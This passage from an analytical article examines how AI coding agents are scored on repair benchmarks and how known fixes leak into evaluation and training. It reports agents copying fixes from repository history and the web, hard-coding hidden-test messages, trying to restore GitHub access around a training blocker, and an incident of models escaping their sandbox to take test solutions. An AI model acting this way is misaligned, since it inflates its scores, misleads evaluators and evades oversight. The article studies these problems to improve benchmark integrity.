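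The paper describes the C/C++ PoCs as binary files that a model can't easily read, unlike the Go programs. The experiment gives weak support for this contrast. The agent already stopped 23 of the 25 C/C++ vulnerabilities without the PoC, which left little room for improvement, and the descriptions already included a crash trace that pointed to the fault. The paper's inventory also lists only ten of the 25 PoCs as binary, with ten text files and five source programs. A better test would give the agent the same bug's PoC in both forms.

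### What a real user would have

Supplying build and test instructions is not oracle leakage, because they exist before the fix and don't depend on it. A developer repairing their own project has these instructions, but someone scanning hundreds of unfamiliar projects for vulnerabilities may not, and the rates without the scripts better reflect that person's situation.

The PoCs are harder to classify. Those for C and C++ mostly came from the original reports, so a user could have supplied them. For Go, 25 came from the reports or advisories, and Le and colleagues wrote the other 37 themselves because they found none. The 95.2% is therefore an estimate for users who can provide a working demonstration of the vulnerability, and more than half of these bugs' reporters may not have been able to. The paper gives only the combined rate, without the separate results for the 25 and the 37 that would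 show how much this matters.

A crash trace is legitimate if the user has the crashing input, because running the buggy version on that input produces the trace. The descriptions may contain some privileged information, since many come from security advisories and the inventory lists the fixing commit as the source for six bugs. If the agent's descriptions of those six drew on the commit messages, the agent had the kind of text shown in the last row of the calendar bug's timeline. This would affect the absolute rates more than the comparisons, since the agent had the same description in both conditions.

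### Information budgets

Le and colleagues use the term "information budget" for what a harness makes available to the agent, including the prompt, the files the agent can read, the tools it can run and any network access. A success rate has no clear meaning without the full list.

In the experiment, one model stopped 95% of 62 Go vulnerabilities when given the PoC and 69% of the same vulnerabilities without it. If two benchmarks each reported one of these scores, a reader might wrongly attribute the gap to a much better model or to harder bugs.

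Showing a model the PoC can raise the share of PoCs stopped by more than switching to a newer model does. When Le and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.0 with the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and kept the prompt the same, that share rose by 12.5 points across all 112 bugs, about half the gain from showing the PoC in Go. The share passing the developers' tests rose by 16.9 points, compared with 6.5 from showing the PoC. (The paper states that this second share improved much more slowly across models, but its figures show the larger rise.) A ranking based only on stopping the PoC could therefore place an older model whose prompt includes the PoC above a newer one that writes better patches.

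No fixed correction can convert a score obtained with one set of inputs into a score for another. The build scripts raised the C/C++ rate by 20 points and left the Go rate about the same, and another model might gain more or less in either language. Existing benchmarks differ in many of the inputs they supply. In Le and colleagues' survey of 13 benchmarks and datasets, ExtractFix supplies only a PoC, VJBench supplies identifiers for the vulnerability and its general type, and PatchAgent supplies a report from a diagnostic tool. CVEfixes, a collection of vulnerabilities that researchers can adapt for repair experiments, includes the fixing commit's message.

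Le and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompt and the list of tools, and reporting a second score without any PoC or build scripts that the benchmark supplies. The second score lets a reader compare models that worked without this help, provided that they ran on the same bugs. If the bugs differ, the scores might disagree for that reason even when the models receive the same information.

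## Fixes that an agent can look up during the test

An agent gathers most of its input during the run by opening files, running programs and, if the harness allows it, reading web pages. Publishing the prompt therefore doesn't show everything the agent received. When the task is to repair an old bug, the agent may be able to look up the existing fix.

### From a fixed prompt to everything within reach

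With a fixed prompt, the experimenter can read the whole input before the run and remove anything that came from the fix. An agent's input grows as it works. After k actions it is

xₖ = (x₀, o₁, o₂, …, oₖ)

where x₀ is the prompt and oᵢ is the output of action i, such as the contents of a file. The agent chooses each action after seeing the earlier outputs, so nobody can list the full input in advance. The experimenter can be sure that a run obeys the time rule only if no available action returns information from the fix. Otherwise, leakage depends on whether the agent happens to find that information, which can differ between models and between two runs of the same model.

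Suppose a researcher turns the calendar bug into a task for an agent. The researcher puts Monday's code in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and installed programs. The fix could still be within reach in four places:

- The repository's stored history. Version control keeps every commit, so setting the files back to Monday's state does not delete Friday's merge or its message, "Clamp day to month end in add_months".
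- The public web. The project's GitHub page shows the merged change and the discussion around it.
- The evaluator's files. The harness needs Thursday's test to score the patch, and an agent can read that test if the harness stores it in the same container.
- Installed software. If the researcher builds the container a year later, it may include a newer release of the calendar library with the corrected function in it.

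An agent can come across the fix without looking for it, because reading a project's recent history is a normal way to start work on unfamiliar code.

### The SWE-bench history leak

In September 2025, Jacob Kahn, a researcher at Meta, opened an issue titled "Repo state loopholes during agentic evaluation" on SWE-bench's GitHub page. The repositories in the benchmark's containers still held commits from after the bug reports, including the fixes. In one run on pytest, a testing tool for Python, the agent noted that later versions had already fixed the bug and decided to apply the same change.

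Members of the SWE-bench team replied publicly that this was an ordinary programming error. Their code was meant to remove the later history, and they had wrongly believed it did. They had read many logs of agent runs without noticing the problem, and thought only recent models had begun to exploit it. They released new containers without the later commits and started work on a website where anyone could search the logs.

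The team also said that the leak affected a tiny fraction of runs and did not change the overall trends. That may have been true for models at the time, but the estimate came from a quick preliminary search, because nobody had an automatic way to check the existing logs.

SWE-bench Pro had the same leak. Dan and colleagues cite two reports of it on the benchmark's GitHub page, one from 2025 and one from 2026. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organization that tracks the performance of AI models, found it separately. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes agents that found fixes in the stored history or downloaded corrected code from the project's online repository. CAIS repaired its own copy of the benchmark and warned that the official copy in the software it used might still have the leak.

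Many benchmarks for repairing security bugs have the same weakness. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets and found six that supply the full repository history without removing the fix. SWE-bench's Python tasks go through several cleaning steps, but for its tasks in other languages, the cleaning removes only the link to the online repository. PatchAgent deletes the history from the copy of the code that it patches but leaves it in the copy that the agent reads. None of the 13 blocks internet access at the network level.

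### Cursor's audit of 731 runs

The most detailed measurement comes from Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5. Jain reports the results in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. (Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend.) Cursor had an AI agent audit 731 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, Max, on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw each task and the full log of the run, but not whether the patch had passed, and judged whether Opus had retrieved the known fix or worked one out.

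By this count, 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. Most of the lookups went through the web. In 57% of all runs, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file online and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it found the future commit in the stored history. (The last two figures include failed runs, so they need not add up to 63%.)

In other runs, agents found less obvious routes. One came across a web page with a copy of SWE-bench's data, including the hidden tests and the reference patch. Another obtained the hidden tests and hard-coded the error message needed to pass them. A third, working on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data, tried to reproduce it with the version of jq installed in its container. The bug did not appear because that version already included the fix. The agent concluded that somebody had fixed the bug and began to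 search for the fix.

Cursor then repeated the benchmarks with sealed runs, in which the agent had no repository history and could connect only to approved sites for installing software packages.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro, open → sealed | SWE-bench Multilingual, open → sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% → 73.0% | 91.16% → 82.03% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% → 54.0% | 79.15% → 71.60% |
| Opus 4.6 Max | Fell by less than 1 point | 76.33% → 76.06% |

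The leak exaggerated the progress between model generations. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Opus 4.8 Max beat Opus 4.6 Max by 14.8 points in the open runs and by 6.0 in the sealed ones. The leak also affected the ranking of the 18 configurations Jain lists for that benchmark, where Composer 2.5 came ninth in the open runs and last in the sealed ones.

Cursor has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells one of the models and recommends its own benchmark, built from private code, as an alternative. But its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain writes that Cursor does not treat the model's open score as reliable.

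The size of the gaps depends on Cursor's set-up. Jain notes that the model tried to find the fix more often when the prompt told it to keep working without stopping. Cursor's containers also predated the SWE-bench team's repair and its further cleaning in early 2026, so newer containers would close part of the history channel even in an open run. The 63% figure relies on the auditor's judgment, for which Jain gives no error rate.

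Sealing a run also removes some legitimate information, such as older commits and online documentation. The score therefore drops both because the agent loses the fix and because it loses material that a user's agent would have had.

### How many of the looked-up bugs the agent could have fixed anyway

Subtracting every success in which the agent looked up the fix assumes that the agent could not have written one itself. If 63% of the successes retrieved the fix, subtracting them all would reduce Opus 4.8 Max's score from 87.1% to 32.2%, less than half of what it scored in the sealed run.

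Let r be the share of all tasks that the agent solved after retrieving the fix, and let s be the share of those tasks that it would also solve without it. If sealing the run makes no difference to the other tasks, the distortion is

D = r × (1 − s)

Here r is 63% of 87.1%, or 54.9%, and D is 87.1% minus 73.0%, or 14.1 percentage points. Solving for s gives 1 − 14.1/54.9, or 74%. On this estimate, Opus 4.8 Max could have solved about three-quarters of the tasks for which it had looked up the answer even without the leak, so the leak inflated its score by much less than its presence in most successes would suggest.

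The estimate depends on the assumption about the other tasks, which Cursor's published figures cannot confirm. By approximate count, the agent solved 637 of the 731 tasks in the open run, 401 of them with a retrieved fix, and 534 in the sealed run, a net loss of 103. But the agent may have solved some tasks in the sealed run that it had failed by chance in the open run. If so, it must have failed more than 103 of the tasks it had solved in the open run.

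This effect is limited because only 94 tasks failed in the open run. If the agent solved all 94 in the sealed run and lost only tasks whose fixes it had retrieved, it would have lost 197 of those 401 tasks and still solved 204, or 51%. At the other extreme, the agent might have solved all 103 lost tasks without retrieving the fix in the open run, then lost them perhaps because it could no longer read documentation. Then s would be 100%. From Cursor's figures, s is therefore between 51% and 100%.

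Work on SWE-bench Pro by Dan and colleagues narrows this range because they followed the same tasks from one condition to the other. On 351 of the tasks it solved, an unnamed leading model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, so s was 68%. The other 114 tasks are 15.6% of the benchmark, close to Cursor's 14.1 points. The model may have failed some of the 114 by chance, which would make the true value of s a little higher.

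Dan and colleagues also cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the benchmark. When its developers blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's successes became failures and only 15 failures became successes. If Opus 4.8 Max had gained just 15 tasks in Cursor's sealed run, s would be at least 71%. The net loss of 171 tasks also shows the distortion can be larger than Cursor found for Opus 4.8 Max. If the comparison covered all 731 tasks, D was about 23 percentage points.

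A high value of s does not prove that the agent can work out these fixes itself, because it may have remembered some of them from training. Sealing the container stops the agent from looking up fixes but does not remove what the model has already learned, and Dan and colleagues note that the public fixes in SWE-bench Pro are older than the models they tested.

### Which models look up the fix

Jain concludes that this behavior is far more common in newer and more sophisticated models, although OpenAI's GPT models generally had smaller gaps. Other measurements only partly support this conclusion.

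*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports scores on SWE-bench Pro with and without the later history. Removing it lowered Opus 4.6's score by 6.87 points, from 57.45% to 50.58%, whereas Cursor had found a drop of less than one point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.66 points and GPT-5.4 lost 3.32. The two evaluations may have used different prompts, effort settings and agent software, any of which could explain the different results for Opus 4.6.

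The logs account for only part of that 6.87-point fall. Opus 4.6 directly displayed the commit containing the reference patch in 4.67% of tasks, so failing all of those tasks without the commit would have lowered its score by at most 4.67 points. The rest could come from other ways of viewing the later history, or from chance.

Datacurve, which produces training data for coding models, counted how often agents tried to recover the fix from the history. In *DeepSWE*, a conference talk about the company's benchmark of that name, James Shi (2026) reported rates of 25% for Opus 4.6, 18% for Opus 4.7, about 1% on average for Google's Gemini models and zero for the GPT models. These figures come from Datacurve's own trials and its reading of SWE-bench Pro logs.

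These rates count attempts, some of which may have failed. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that Datacurve's analysis gave both Opus models a verdict of "CHEATED" in more than 12% of the SWE-bench Pro runs Datacurve reviewed. That verdict was for runs that passed by reading the answer, which may explain why the figure is lower. The percentages are hard to reconcile exactly without the number of runs behind each one.

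In Datacurve's figures, the older Opus 4.6 attempted more lookups than Opus 4.7, so lookups do not simply increase with newer models. Like Cursor, Datacurve has an alternative to promote, in its case DeepSWE. Engineers wrote its 113 tasks specifically for the benchmark, so there are no published fixes for an agent to find.

GPT models were among those that looked up solutions in an audit by Superconductor, which sells a shared workspace for coding agents. The company built a benchmark from ten merged pull requests in its own private code. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* describes the audit, which covered 339 runs by 38 combinations of model, settings and agent software. In 49 runs (14%), the agent retrieved the original solution. It directly reused the solution in 32 of them and relied on it without copying it in the other 17. GPT-5.6 models accounted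 for 16 of the 49 runs, and xAI's Grok 4.5 for 20.

After the company closed the leak, Grok 4.5 at its highest effort setting, running in Cursor, fell from first place to eighth, and Composer 2.5 fell from eighth to 16th. These positions are imprecise because the benchmark has only ten tasks. The tasks are also substantial pieces of development work, which may not resemble bug fixes.

The audit also shows that private code does not prevent this kind of leak. A private repository keeps its solutions off the public web and probably out of most models' training data. But Superconductor's agents had access to the company's own repository, whose history and pull requests contained the merged solutions. In 12 of the 49 runs, the agents searched GitHub as well as the local copy.

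These results do not support a fixed ranking of models by their tendency to look up fixes. The software around the model can affect its score as much as the leak does. In CAIS's tests, GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% on SWE-bench Pro with OpenAI's own agent software and 50.5% with a simpler program that offered only a command line. That 4.2-point difference is larger than the 3.32 points GPT-5.4 lost when *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* removed the later history. Measuring how much a leak affects a model requires comparing runs with and without the leak, with everything else unchanged.

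### Three incidents in vulnerability repair

Le and colleagues describe in detail how the lookups happen in individual runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5.

One task concerned a bug in xz, a Go compression package, that let a function read input without limit. The researchers left Claude Code's web tools on, as they are by default. After reading the bug description, the agent made four web requests about the function, and the last one fetched the project's own patch. Eleven turns later, it submitted a fix that passed both the PoC and the developers' test. In its closing message, the agent credited a similar fix in Go's standard library. An earlier fix in another project would be a legitimate source, but the xz patch did not exist when the bug was new.

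Another incident came from how the harness stored its files. In an early version, Le and colleagues kept the build instructions, the tests and the upstream patch in one directory and told the agent to consult it when necessary. They later recreated this arrangement for a crash in PHP's debugger. The agent's first six actions all involved the directory. A configuration file there gave the location of the reference patch, and the agent's code changes were identical to that patch.

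The agent followed its instructions when it opened the directory, and it bypassed no protection. Le and colleagues estimate that such misplaced files affected about 5% of cases in a full run of their dataset. That is enough to reverse the ranking of two systems whose scores differ by a few points.

More capable agents may be able to access files that the experimenter believes are out of reach. Rajendhran cites an incident disclosed by OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its models when they escaped their isolated environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems and took the test solutions from a database.

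The remaining incident is less clearly a leak. It involved bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous code from web pages. For this experiment, Le and colleagues left the full history in the container. According to the bug description, the problem was a regression of an earlier issue, number 56. The agent searched the history for that issue, found the commit that had fixed it, and copied its approach almost line for line. The result closely matched the developers' new fix and passed all the tests.

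Le and colleagues call this leakage through the history but acknowledge that a developer would have done the same. Under the time rule, the old commit is deployment-time information, because it existed before anyone reported the new bug. The mention of issue 56 is also legitimate if the bug's reporter wrote it. It would be privileged only if somebody added it after diagnosing the problem.

### Developers search too

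The bluemonday case gives some support to the objection that a test might be less realistic if the agent cannot read a project's history or search the web. Developers routinely do both, and an agent that does both is more useful than one that can do neither. Jain accepts that some evaluations should allow these tools, because those evaluations are meant to test how well an agent uses the material around a real project.

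But an agent can't look up the fix for a new bug. When the user asks for help on Monday, the calendar library's history ends on Monday, and no web page mentions the choice of 28 February. Even if the agent searched as skillfully as it did on the benchmark, it would find nothing to copy, so the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 Max gained from open access on SWE-bench Pro would mostly disappear for bugs like this one.

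The objection is stronger for older material. For instance, the change that introduced a regression is part of a project's history, and Ho and colleagues found that it helped models repair the bug. Cursor's sealed runs removed this kind of information along with the fix. The research institute Epoch AI describes a narrower approach in *SWE-bench Verified*, its account of how it runs the benchmark. It removes only the history that came after the original issue, which leaves the agent with roughly the history a developer would have had. It also blocks the network.

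Some evaluators penalize agents for searching the version history. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), the evaluators blocked the commands that display the history where they could, and otherwise counted any successful run that used one of two such commands as a failure. This rule also fails agents that read only old commits, which might happen often. In Superconductor's audit, all 339 agents used version-control commands, most commonly the one that lists past commits, but only 49 retrieved the solution.

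The web is harder to handle than the commit history, because an experimenter can delete commits by date but cannot easily give an agent the web as it was on the day of the bug report. Rosset and colleagues had the same problem with company websites. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* blocked web access altogether and acknowledged that the agent then cannot open the links or images in some bug reports. A score measured without web access may therefore somewhat underestimate how well an agent will do with web access in practice.

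Users sometimes ask for help with bugs that someone has already fixed. For example, a company may still be running an old release of the calendar library a year after Friday's merge. The best response to its bug report is to find and apply the existing fix, which is deployment-time information because it existed before the request.

If q is the share of requests for which a fix is already public, Cursor's two scores give a rough forecast for Opus 4.8 Max:

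expected success rate = q × 87.1% + (1 − q) × 73.0%

This assumes that the users' bugs are as difficult as those in SWE-bench Pro. If one request in ten has a public fix, the forecast is 74.4%, much closer to the sealed score than to the open one. The open score would be the right forecast only if every request had a public fix (q = 100%), as in a benchmark built entirely from bugs that developers have already fixed.

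## Training on inputs that contain the answer

A model can also receive the known fix during training. Training on past bugs and their fixes is legitimate in itself, since the fix serves as the target that the model learns to produce. The trouble starts when the fix, or something derived from it, is part of the input as well. Let x again be the legitimate input and z the privileged addition. The information can then enter in three ways:

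| Where the privileged information goes | Training input | Test input | Input in use | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into the training targets only | x | x | x | A fair forecast |
| Into the training inputs | x and z | x | x | Low if the model relies on z |
| Into the training and test inputs | x and z | x and z | x | Too high |

A code-repair model trained on inputs that contain the answer may come to depend on it. If the test inputs leave the answer out, the model scores poorly and its developers can correct the problem before release. If the test inputs also contain the answer, the model scores well, and the problem appears only when people use the model on inputs without the answer.

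### A teacher that sees more than the student

In 2009, Vapnik and Vashist set out the theory of a legitimate way to train on extra information, which they called learning using privileged information. *A Selective Survey on Versatile Knowledge Distillation Paradigm for Neural Network Models* (2020) defines it as a setting in which each example comes with additional information at training time but not at test time.

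*Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz and colleagues, 2015) connects this idea to distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). Its method, generalized distillation, has three steps. Let xᵢ be the ordinary input for example i, xᵢ* the teacher's input and yᵢ the correct answer.

1. The teacher learns to predict yᵢ from xᵢ*.
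2. The teacher's scores for each example become a soft label, sᵢ = σ(f_t(xᵢ*)/T). Here f_t is the teacher, σ turns scores into probabilities, and a higher temperature T makes those probabilities more even.
3. The student, f_s, receives only xᵢ and learns to match both the correct answer and the soft label. Its training minimizes the average of (1 − λ) ℓ(yᵢ, σ(f_s(xᵢ))) + λ ℓ(sᵢ, σ(f_s(xᵢ))), where ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch and λ sets the weight of the teacher's opinion.

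Ordinary distillation is the special case in which the teacher and student receive the same input and the student is much smaller. In Vapnik's version, xᵢ* is a privileged description of xᵢ, and the teacher is the simpler model.

In code repair, a teacher might read the developers' review discussion and assign 90% probability to `add_months` as the faulty function and 8% to the function that calls it. The student can learn more from these probabilities than from the function's name alone. The student's only input is still Monday's code, so testing it doesn't break the time rule.

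The extra input is useful only if it explains the answer. If xᵢ* simply contained yᵢ, the teacher could copy it, the soft label would match the correct answer, and the student would learn nothing more than it would from ordinary training.

### The imitation gap

A student can also learn the wrong lesson from a teacher that has too much information. The user who reported the calendar bug did not specify whether the February event should fall on the 28th or be skipped. Suppose a training set contains many bugs like this, and the developers chose each option half the time. A teacher that has seen the reference patches always picks the right one. A student trained to imitate the teacher's actions learns their average over everything it cannot see:

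π_S(a | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) π_T(a | x, z)

The student and the teacher take action a with probabilities π_S and π_T, respectively. In this case z is the developers' choice, so the student learns to pick each option with 50% probability.

If the student only has to predict, 50/50 is the best answer that x supports. But an agent can look for more evidence. Suppose the calendar library also has a function `add_years`, which turns 29 February 2024 into 28 February 2025. An agent that read it on Monday would have a good reason to choose 28 February. The teacher already has the answer, so it never opens that function. Investigating therefore has zero probability in every term of the sum, and the student learns not to do it.

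If such precedents pointed to the right choice 90% of the time, an agent that looked for them would be right 90% of the time and the student 50% of the time. More demonstrations from the same teacher would not help the student. When the split is uneven, imitation can also do worse than a fixed rule. If developers chose the 28th in 80% of cases, a student that picked each option at its learned rate would be right 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while always choosing the 28th would be right 80% of the time.

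*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) introduced the term "imitation gap" for this shortfall. The gap makes the student weaker but doesn't inflate its score, because a test on legitimate inputs measures the weaker student correctly. Rewarding the student for successful patches can narrow the gap by reinforcing investigation, provided the student sometimes tries it.

### Explanations written with the fix in view

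Language models often train on written reasoning as well as on answers, and the correct fix can shape that reasoning. The practice goes back to STaR, a method that Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. A model wrote out its reasoning for a set of questions, and the researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that would justify it, a step they called rationalization. They then removed the hint and trained the model as if it had produced the reasoning unaided.

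For the calendar bug, this procedure might produce an explanation that starts at line 84 of `Dates.java`, followed by the claim that the day should not exceed the end of the month. Every statement in it could be true, but it would include no step leading from the bug report to that file and no reason to prefer 28 February to skipping the month. A model trained on many such explanations may learn to name a location and a cause confidently without having looked for either.

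Checking the final patch doesn't filter out unsound explanations, because a model that has the reference patch can produce a correct one however poor its reasoning is. A correct patch is some evidence of sound reasoning when the model works without a hint. It would be better to check whether each claim in the explanation follows from the files and test results the model had opened by that point.

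Instructions to keep the answer out of the text may not be enough. Shi, Yang and Chen had an agent with access to the patch describe the causes of bugs, and instructed it not to mention the location or the fix. Its descriptions still helped another agent. The researchers wanted that help, but an explanation written for training could pass on information from the fix unintentionally.

Newer self-distillation methods use one model as both teacher and student. The student copy attempts the task from the legitimate input, and the teacher copy, with the solution or other feedback in its prompt, assigns a probability to each part of the attempt. This has an advantage over rationalization because the student trains on its own attempts, including its mistakes, but the imitation gap can still arise. A teacher that has seen the patch does not need to read `add_years`, so it may assign a low probability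 to opening that function. Training would then discourage the step that the student needs.

A teacher that works under the same conditions as the student avoids the problem. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training a coding model on recordings of a larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, working in several kinds of agent software. The team discarded recordings of failed tasks, so it used the known answer only to select examples. However, this filter would also keep any recording in which the teacher had found the fix in the repository's history.

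### Pull-request text as a problem description

The same report contains a likely case of privileged information in the training input. The Qwen team turned GitHub pull requests into exercises, each with a problem description, some code and the edit to be made. They took the problem description from the linked issue if there was one, and otherwise from the pull request's title and description, which developers normally write when they submit the change. For the calendar bug, such an exercise could begin with "Clamp day to month end in add_months" and ask the model to make that edit.

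According to the report, the exercises encourage the model to locate bugs. An exercise that names the buggy function gives little practice at this, though it could still teach the model to follow precise instructions, which users also give. The team did make the search harder by including other relevant files alongside the edited one.

For a separate set of about 800,000 tasks, the Qwen team inserted bugs into working code and generated an issue description for each. They left out the test files that triggered the bugs to discourage shortcuts. Even without those files, a generated description can reveal too much if the model writing it knows which line was altered.

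### Repair models trained on marked lines

Some repair models received the location of the fix in both training and testing. In *SequenceR*, Chen, Kommrusch and colleagues (2019) treated repair as translation from a faulty line of Java to a corrected one. They trained the model on 35,578 one-line fixes from open-source projects. Each input contained the faulty line between two special markers, the rest of its method, and an outline of the surrounding class. The commit history supplied the location, since each commit records which line the developer replaced.

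The main test used 4,711 other one-line fixes, again with the faulty line marked. A success meant reproducing the developer's line exactly among 50 candidates. To find out which parts of the input mattered, Chen and colleagues retrained the model on reduced versions of it, ten times each:

| Input in training and testing | Exact fixes, average run | Exact fixes, best run |
|---|---|---|
| Marked line with its context | 859 (18.2%) | 950 (20.2%) |
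| Faulty line alone | 738 (15.7%) | 826 (17.5%) |
| Context without the marks | 331 (7.0%) | 412 (8.7%) |

The faulty line by itself was worth more than twice as much as all the surrounding code without the marks. (The paper's text gives 356 fixes without the marks, which matches neither figure in its table.)

Even the unmarked input reveals part of the fault's location. To keep the input short, Chen and colleagues removed the bodies of all methods except the faulty one and trimmed long inputs around the faulty line. A model could therefore identify the faulty method without the marks. The average of 331 was achieved without the exact line marked, and a model that also had to find the method might do worse.

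Chen and colleagues also tested SequenceR on the 75 Defects4J bugs that developers had fixed by replacing one line, again giving it the faulty line. It correctly fixed 14. They said they assumed perfect fault localization to study patch writing alone, and they estimated the result without that assumption. GZoltar, a localization tool, found the faulty line for nine of the 14, which would lower the success rate from 18.7% to 12.0%. Three older tools, which had to find the fault themselves, had fixed 22, 19 and 17 of the same 75 bugs.

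This estimate is closer to practical use than the retraining experiment. A user of SequenceR would run the model trained on marked lines and let a tool place the marks, and the tool would misplace some of them. The model has never seen a misplaced mark in training, and its output always replaces the marked line, so a misplaced mark usually rules out the right repair. *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands. A differentiated replication study on LLMs* (2025) makes a similar point about prompting a language model to replace exactly the vulnerable lines, where even a small displacement would be disruptive. General-purpose models are less rigid, but in *PATCHEVAL* (2025) three of them repaired fewer vulnerabilities on average with an imprecise location (42.7) than with none (46.3).

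### VRepair and VulRepair

VRepair, from some of the same researchers as SequenceR, applied the approach to security vulnerabilities in C. *VulRepair* (Fu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2022) replaced VRepair's network with CodeT5, a model already trained on a large body of code, and followed VRepair's data preparation exactly to keep the comparison fair. Every input, in both the training and test data, contained a vulnerable function, markers around the code to be repaired, and a tag for the type of vulnerability, such as "use after free".

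VulRepair reproduced the developers' fix for 745 of 1,706 test functions (44%), compared with 23% for VRepair. It had 50 attempts at each function, and its first attempt was right 30% of the time. The dataset had no tests to run, so a user with similar bugs would have to read all 50 candidates to find the right one.

Fu and colleagues present the 745 repairs as evidence of practical value. Among the study's limits, they discuss model settings, other datasets and the strict scoring rule, but not the markers. The result could be a fair forecast for a security analyst who has already identified the exact code to change. *Multi-LLM Collaboration + Data-Centric Innovation = 2x Better Vulnerability Repair* (2024), which introduced a later model called VulMaster, explicitly assumes such perfect fault localization. It describes an experienced engineer who checks a localization tool's output before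 using the repair model.

The vulnerability tag may also be privileged information, depending on when it was assigned. Big-Vul and CVEfixes, the two collections behind the dataset, sometimes give the same function different vulnerability types because the official vulnerability database changed between their collection dates. Rosset and colleagues described this problem of constantly updated records.

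In a replication, *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) found a much larger distortion from another source, duplication between the training and test data. They noticed that the trained models made repairs that required information found only in the corrected code. After they removed repeats within each part of the dataset, 796 of the 1,615 remaining test examples (49%) also appeared in the training data.

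With the original data, VulRepair averaged 40.42% over six training runs, close to the published 44%. When Yadav and Wilson removed the shared examples from the test set, the average fell to 13.17%, which implies that the model had reproduced roughly two-thirds of the fixes that were also in its training data. Removing the shared examples from the training set instead, which left less data to learn from, lowered the average to 8.91%. Removing further copies that differed only in their vulnerability tag lowered the two averages to 10.27% and 7.14%.

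This drop measures memorization. The line markers stayed in the inputs, so the replication does not show how much they contributed. Even the lower scores depend on someone having marked the code to be changed. SequenceR lost more than half its successes without markers, which suggests that they may matter a great deal here too, although SequenceR was a different model, trained on one-line fixes in another language.

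### Reinforcement learning with the fix in reach

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts many tasks, and training makes the actions that earned a reward more likely. For code repair, the reward usually depends on whether the patch passes the hidden tests. If the agent's environment still contains the fix, copying it earns the same reward as working it out.

Let q be the probability that the agent tries to retrieve the fix, a the success rate when it does, and b its success rate when it repairs the bug itself. The expected reward is

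J = q × a + (1 − q) × b

The expected reward increases with q whenever a is greater than b. Suppose retrieval works 95% of the time and genuine repair 40%. If training raises q from 5% to 90%, the expected reward rises from 43% to 90%.

A new bug has no fix to retrieve. If the agent gives up after a failed search, its success rate on new bugs falls from 38% to 4%. If it then tries to repair the bug itself, it succeeds 40% of the time both before and after training, so the doubled reward reflects no gain in repair ability. In either case, nine out of ten training attempts now give the agent practice at searching.

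The simplest training rule changes q at a rate proportional to q(1 − q)(a − b). That rate is very small while retrieval is rare, so a leak may have almost no visible effect early in training, and then retrieval may quickly become common. Developers who inspect only early runs could miss the leak.

Several developers have reported that this happened to them. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a tendency to earn rewards by looking at future commits. Its evidence comes from training another model, Qwen3-32B, in containers that still held the later history. The developers counted telltale terms in the agent's commands, such as `git log --all`, which lists commits from every branch. This measures attempts, and it can include harmless searches and miss less obvious attempts. The developers then cleaned their training containers using the SWE-bench team's published method and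 switched to the newest SWE-bench containers for evaluation. They report that repeated checks found no such behavior in their own model.

The Qwen team cleaned the history by removing the links to the online repository, along with its branches and tags, but found that this was not enough. Later in training, the agents began trying to restore the link to GitHub, clone the project again or download its history with general web commands. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* associates this behavior with the model's increasing capability.

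Agents need the network to install packages and read documentation, so the team kept it available and blocked any command that contained both a link to a repository and a term such as `git`, `curl` or `wget`. The agent was told that the action was prohibited. With this blocker in place, the average attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns during training, which the team interprets as a new ability to work on long tasks. They report that manual inspection confirmed the blocker had effectively eliminated the lookups.

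The rule checks the wording of a command, so an agent could in principle still install a newer release of the calendar library from a package site and read the corrected function there. The report's description of its benchmark tests lists the removal of links, branches and tags, which had proved insufficient in training, but doesn't specify whether the blocker was also active.

*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that, in early experiments, models took existing solutions from their environments both during training, where they earned rewards, and during evaluation on SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench. On a Django task from SWE-bench, the model displayed the commit containing the fix, changed the function to match and checked the result. In a training environment called CodeWorld, it copied the required code from a leftover build folder. On a FeatureBench task, it recovered the code from a parallel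 source directory and fixed the resulting import errors.

Deleting the commit history would have stopped only the first of these. The developers also removed installed copies of the project, build folders and parallel source directories. They isolated the test files and restored them before scoring, so an agent could not raise its score by editing the tests.

Developers' own reports are the main evidence of what happened in training, since a test score can't show how a model acquired a habit. Composer 2.5's score on SWE-bench Pro dropped by 20.7 points in Cursor's sealed runs. Training that rewarded retrieval could explain the drop, but so could a general skill at searching that the model learned from legitimate tasks.

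## The same error in other uses of machine learning

Many other fields test predictions on old records, and researchers there have made the same mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) collected 22 papers that reported leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies (329 in an earlier version). They call the total a lower bound, partly because most of the 22 papers checked only the text of the studies, not their code. The total covers all eight types of leakage in their taxonomy, so it doesn't show how many studies gave a model an illegitimate input.

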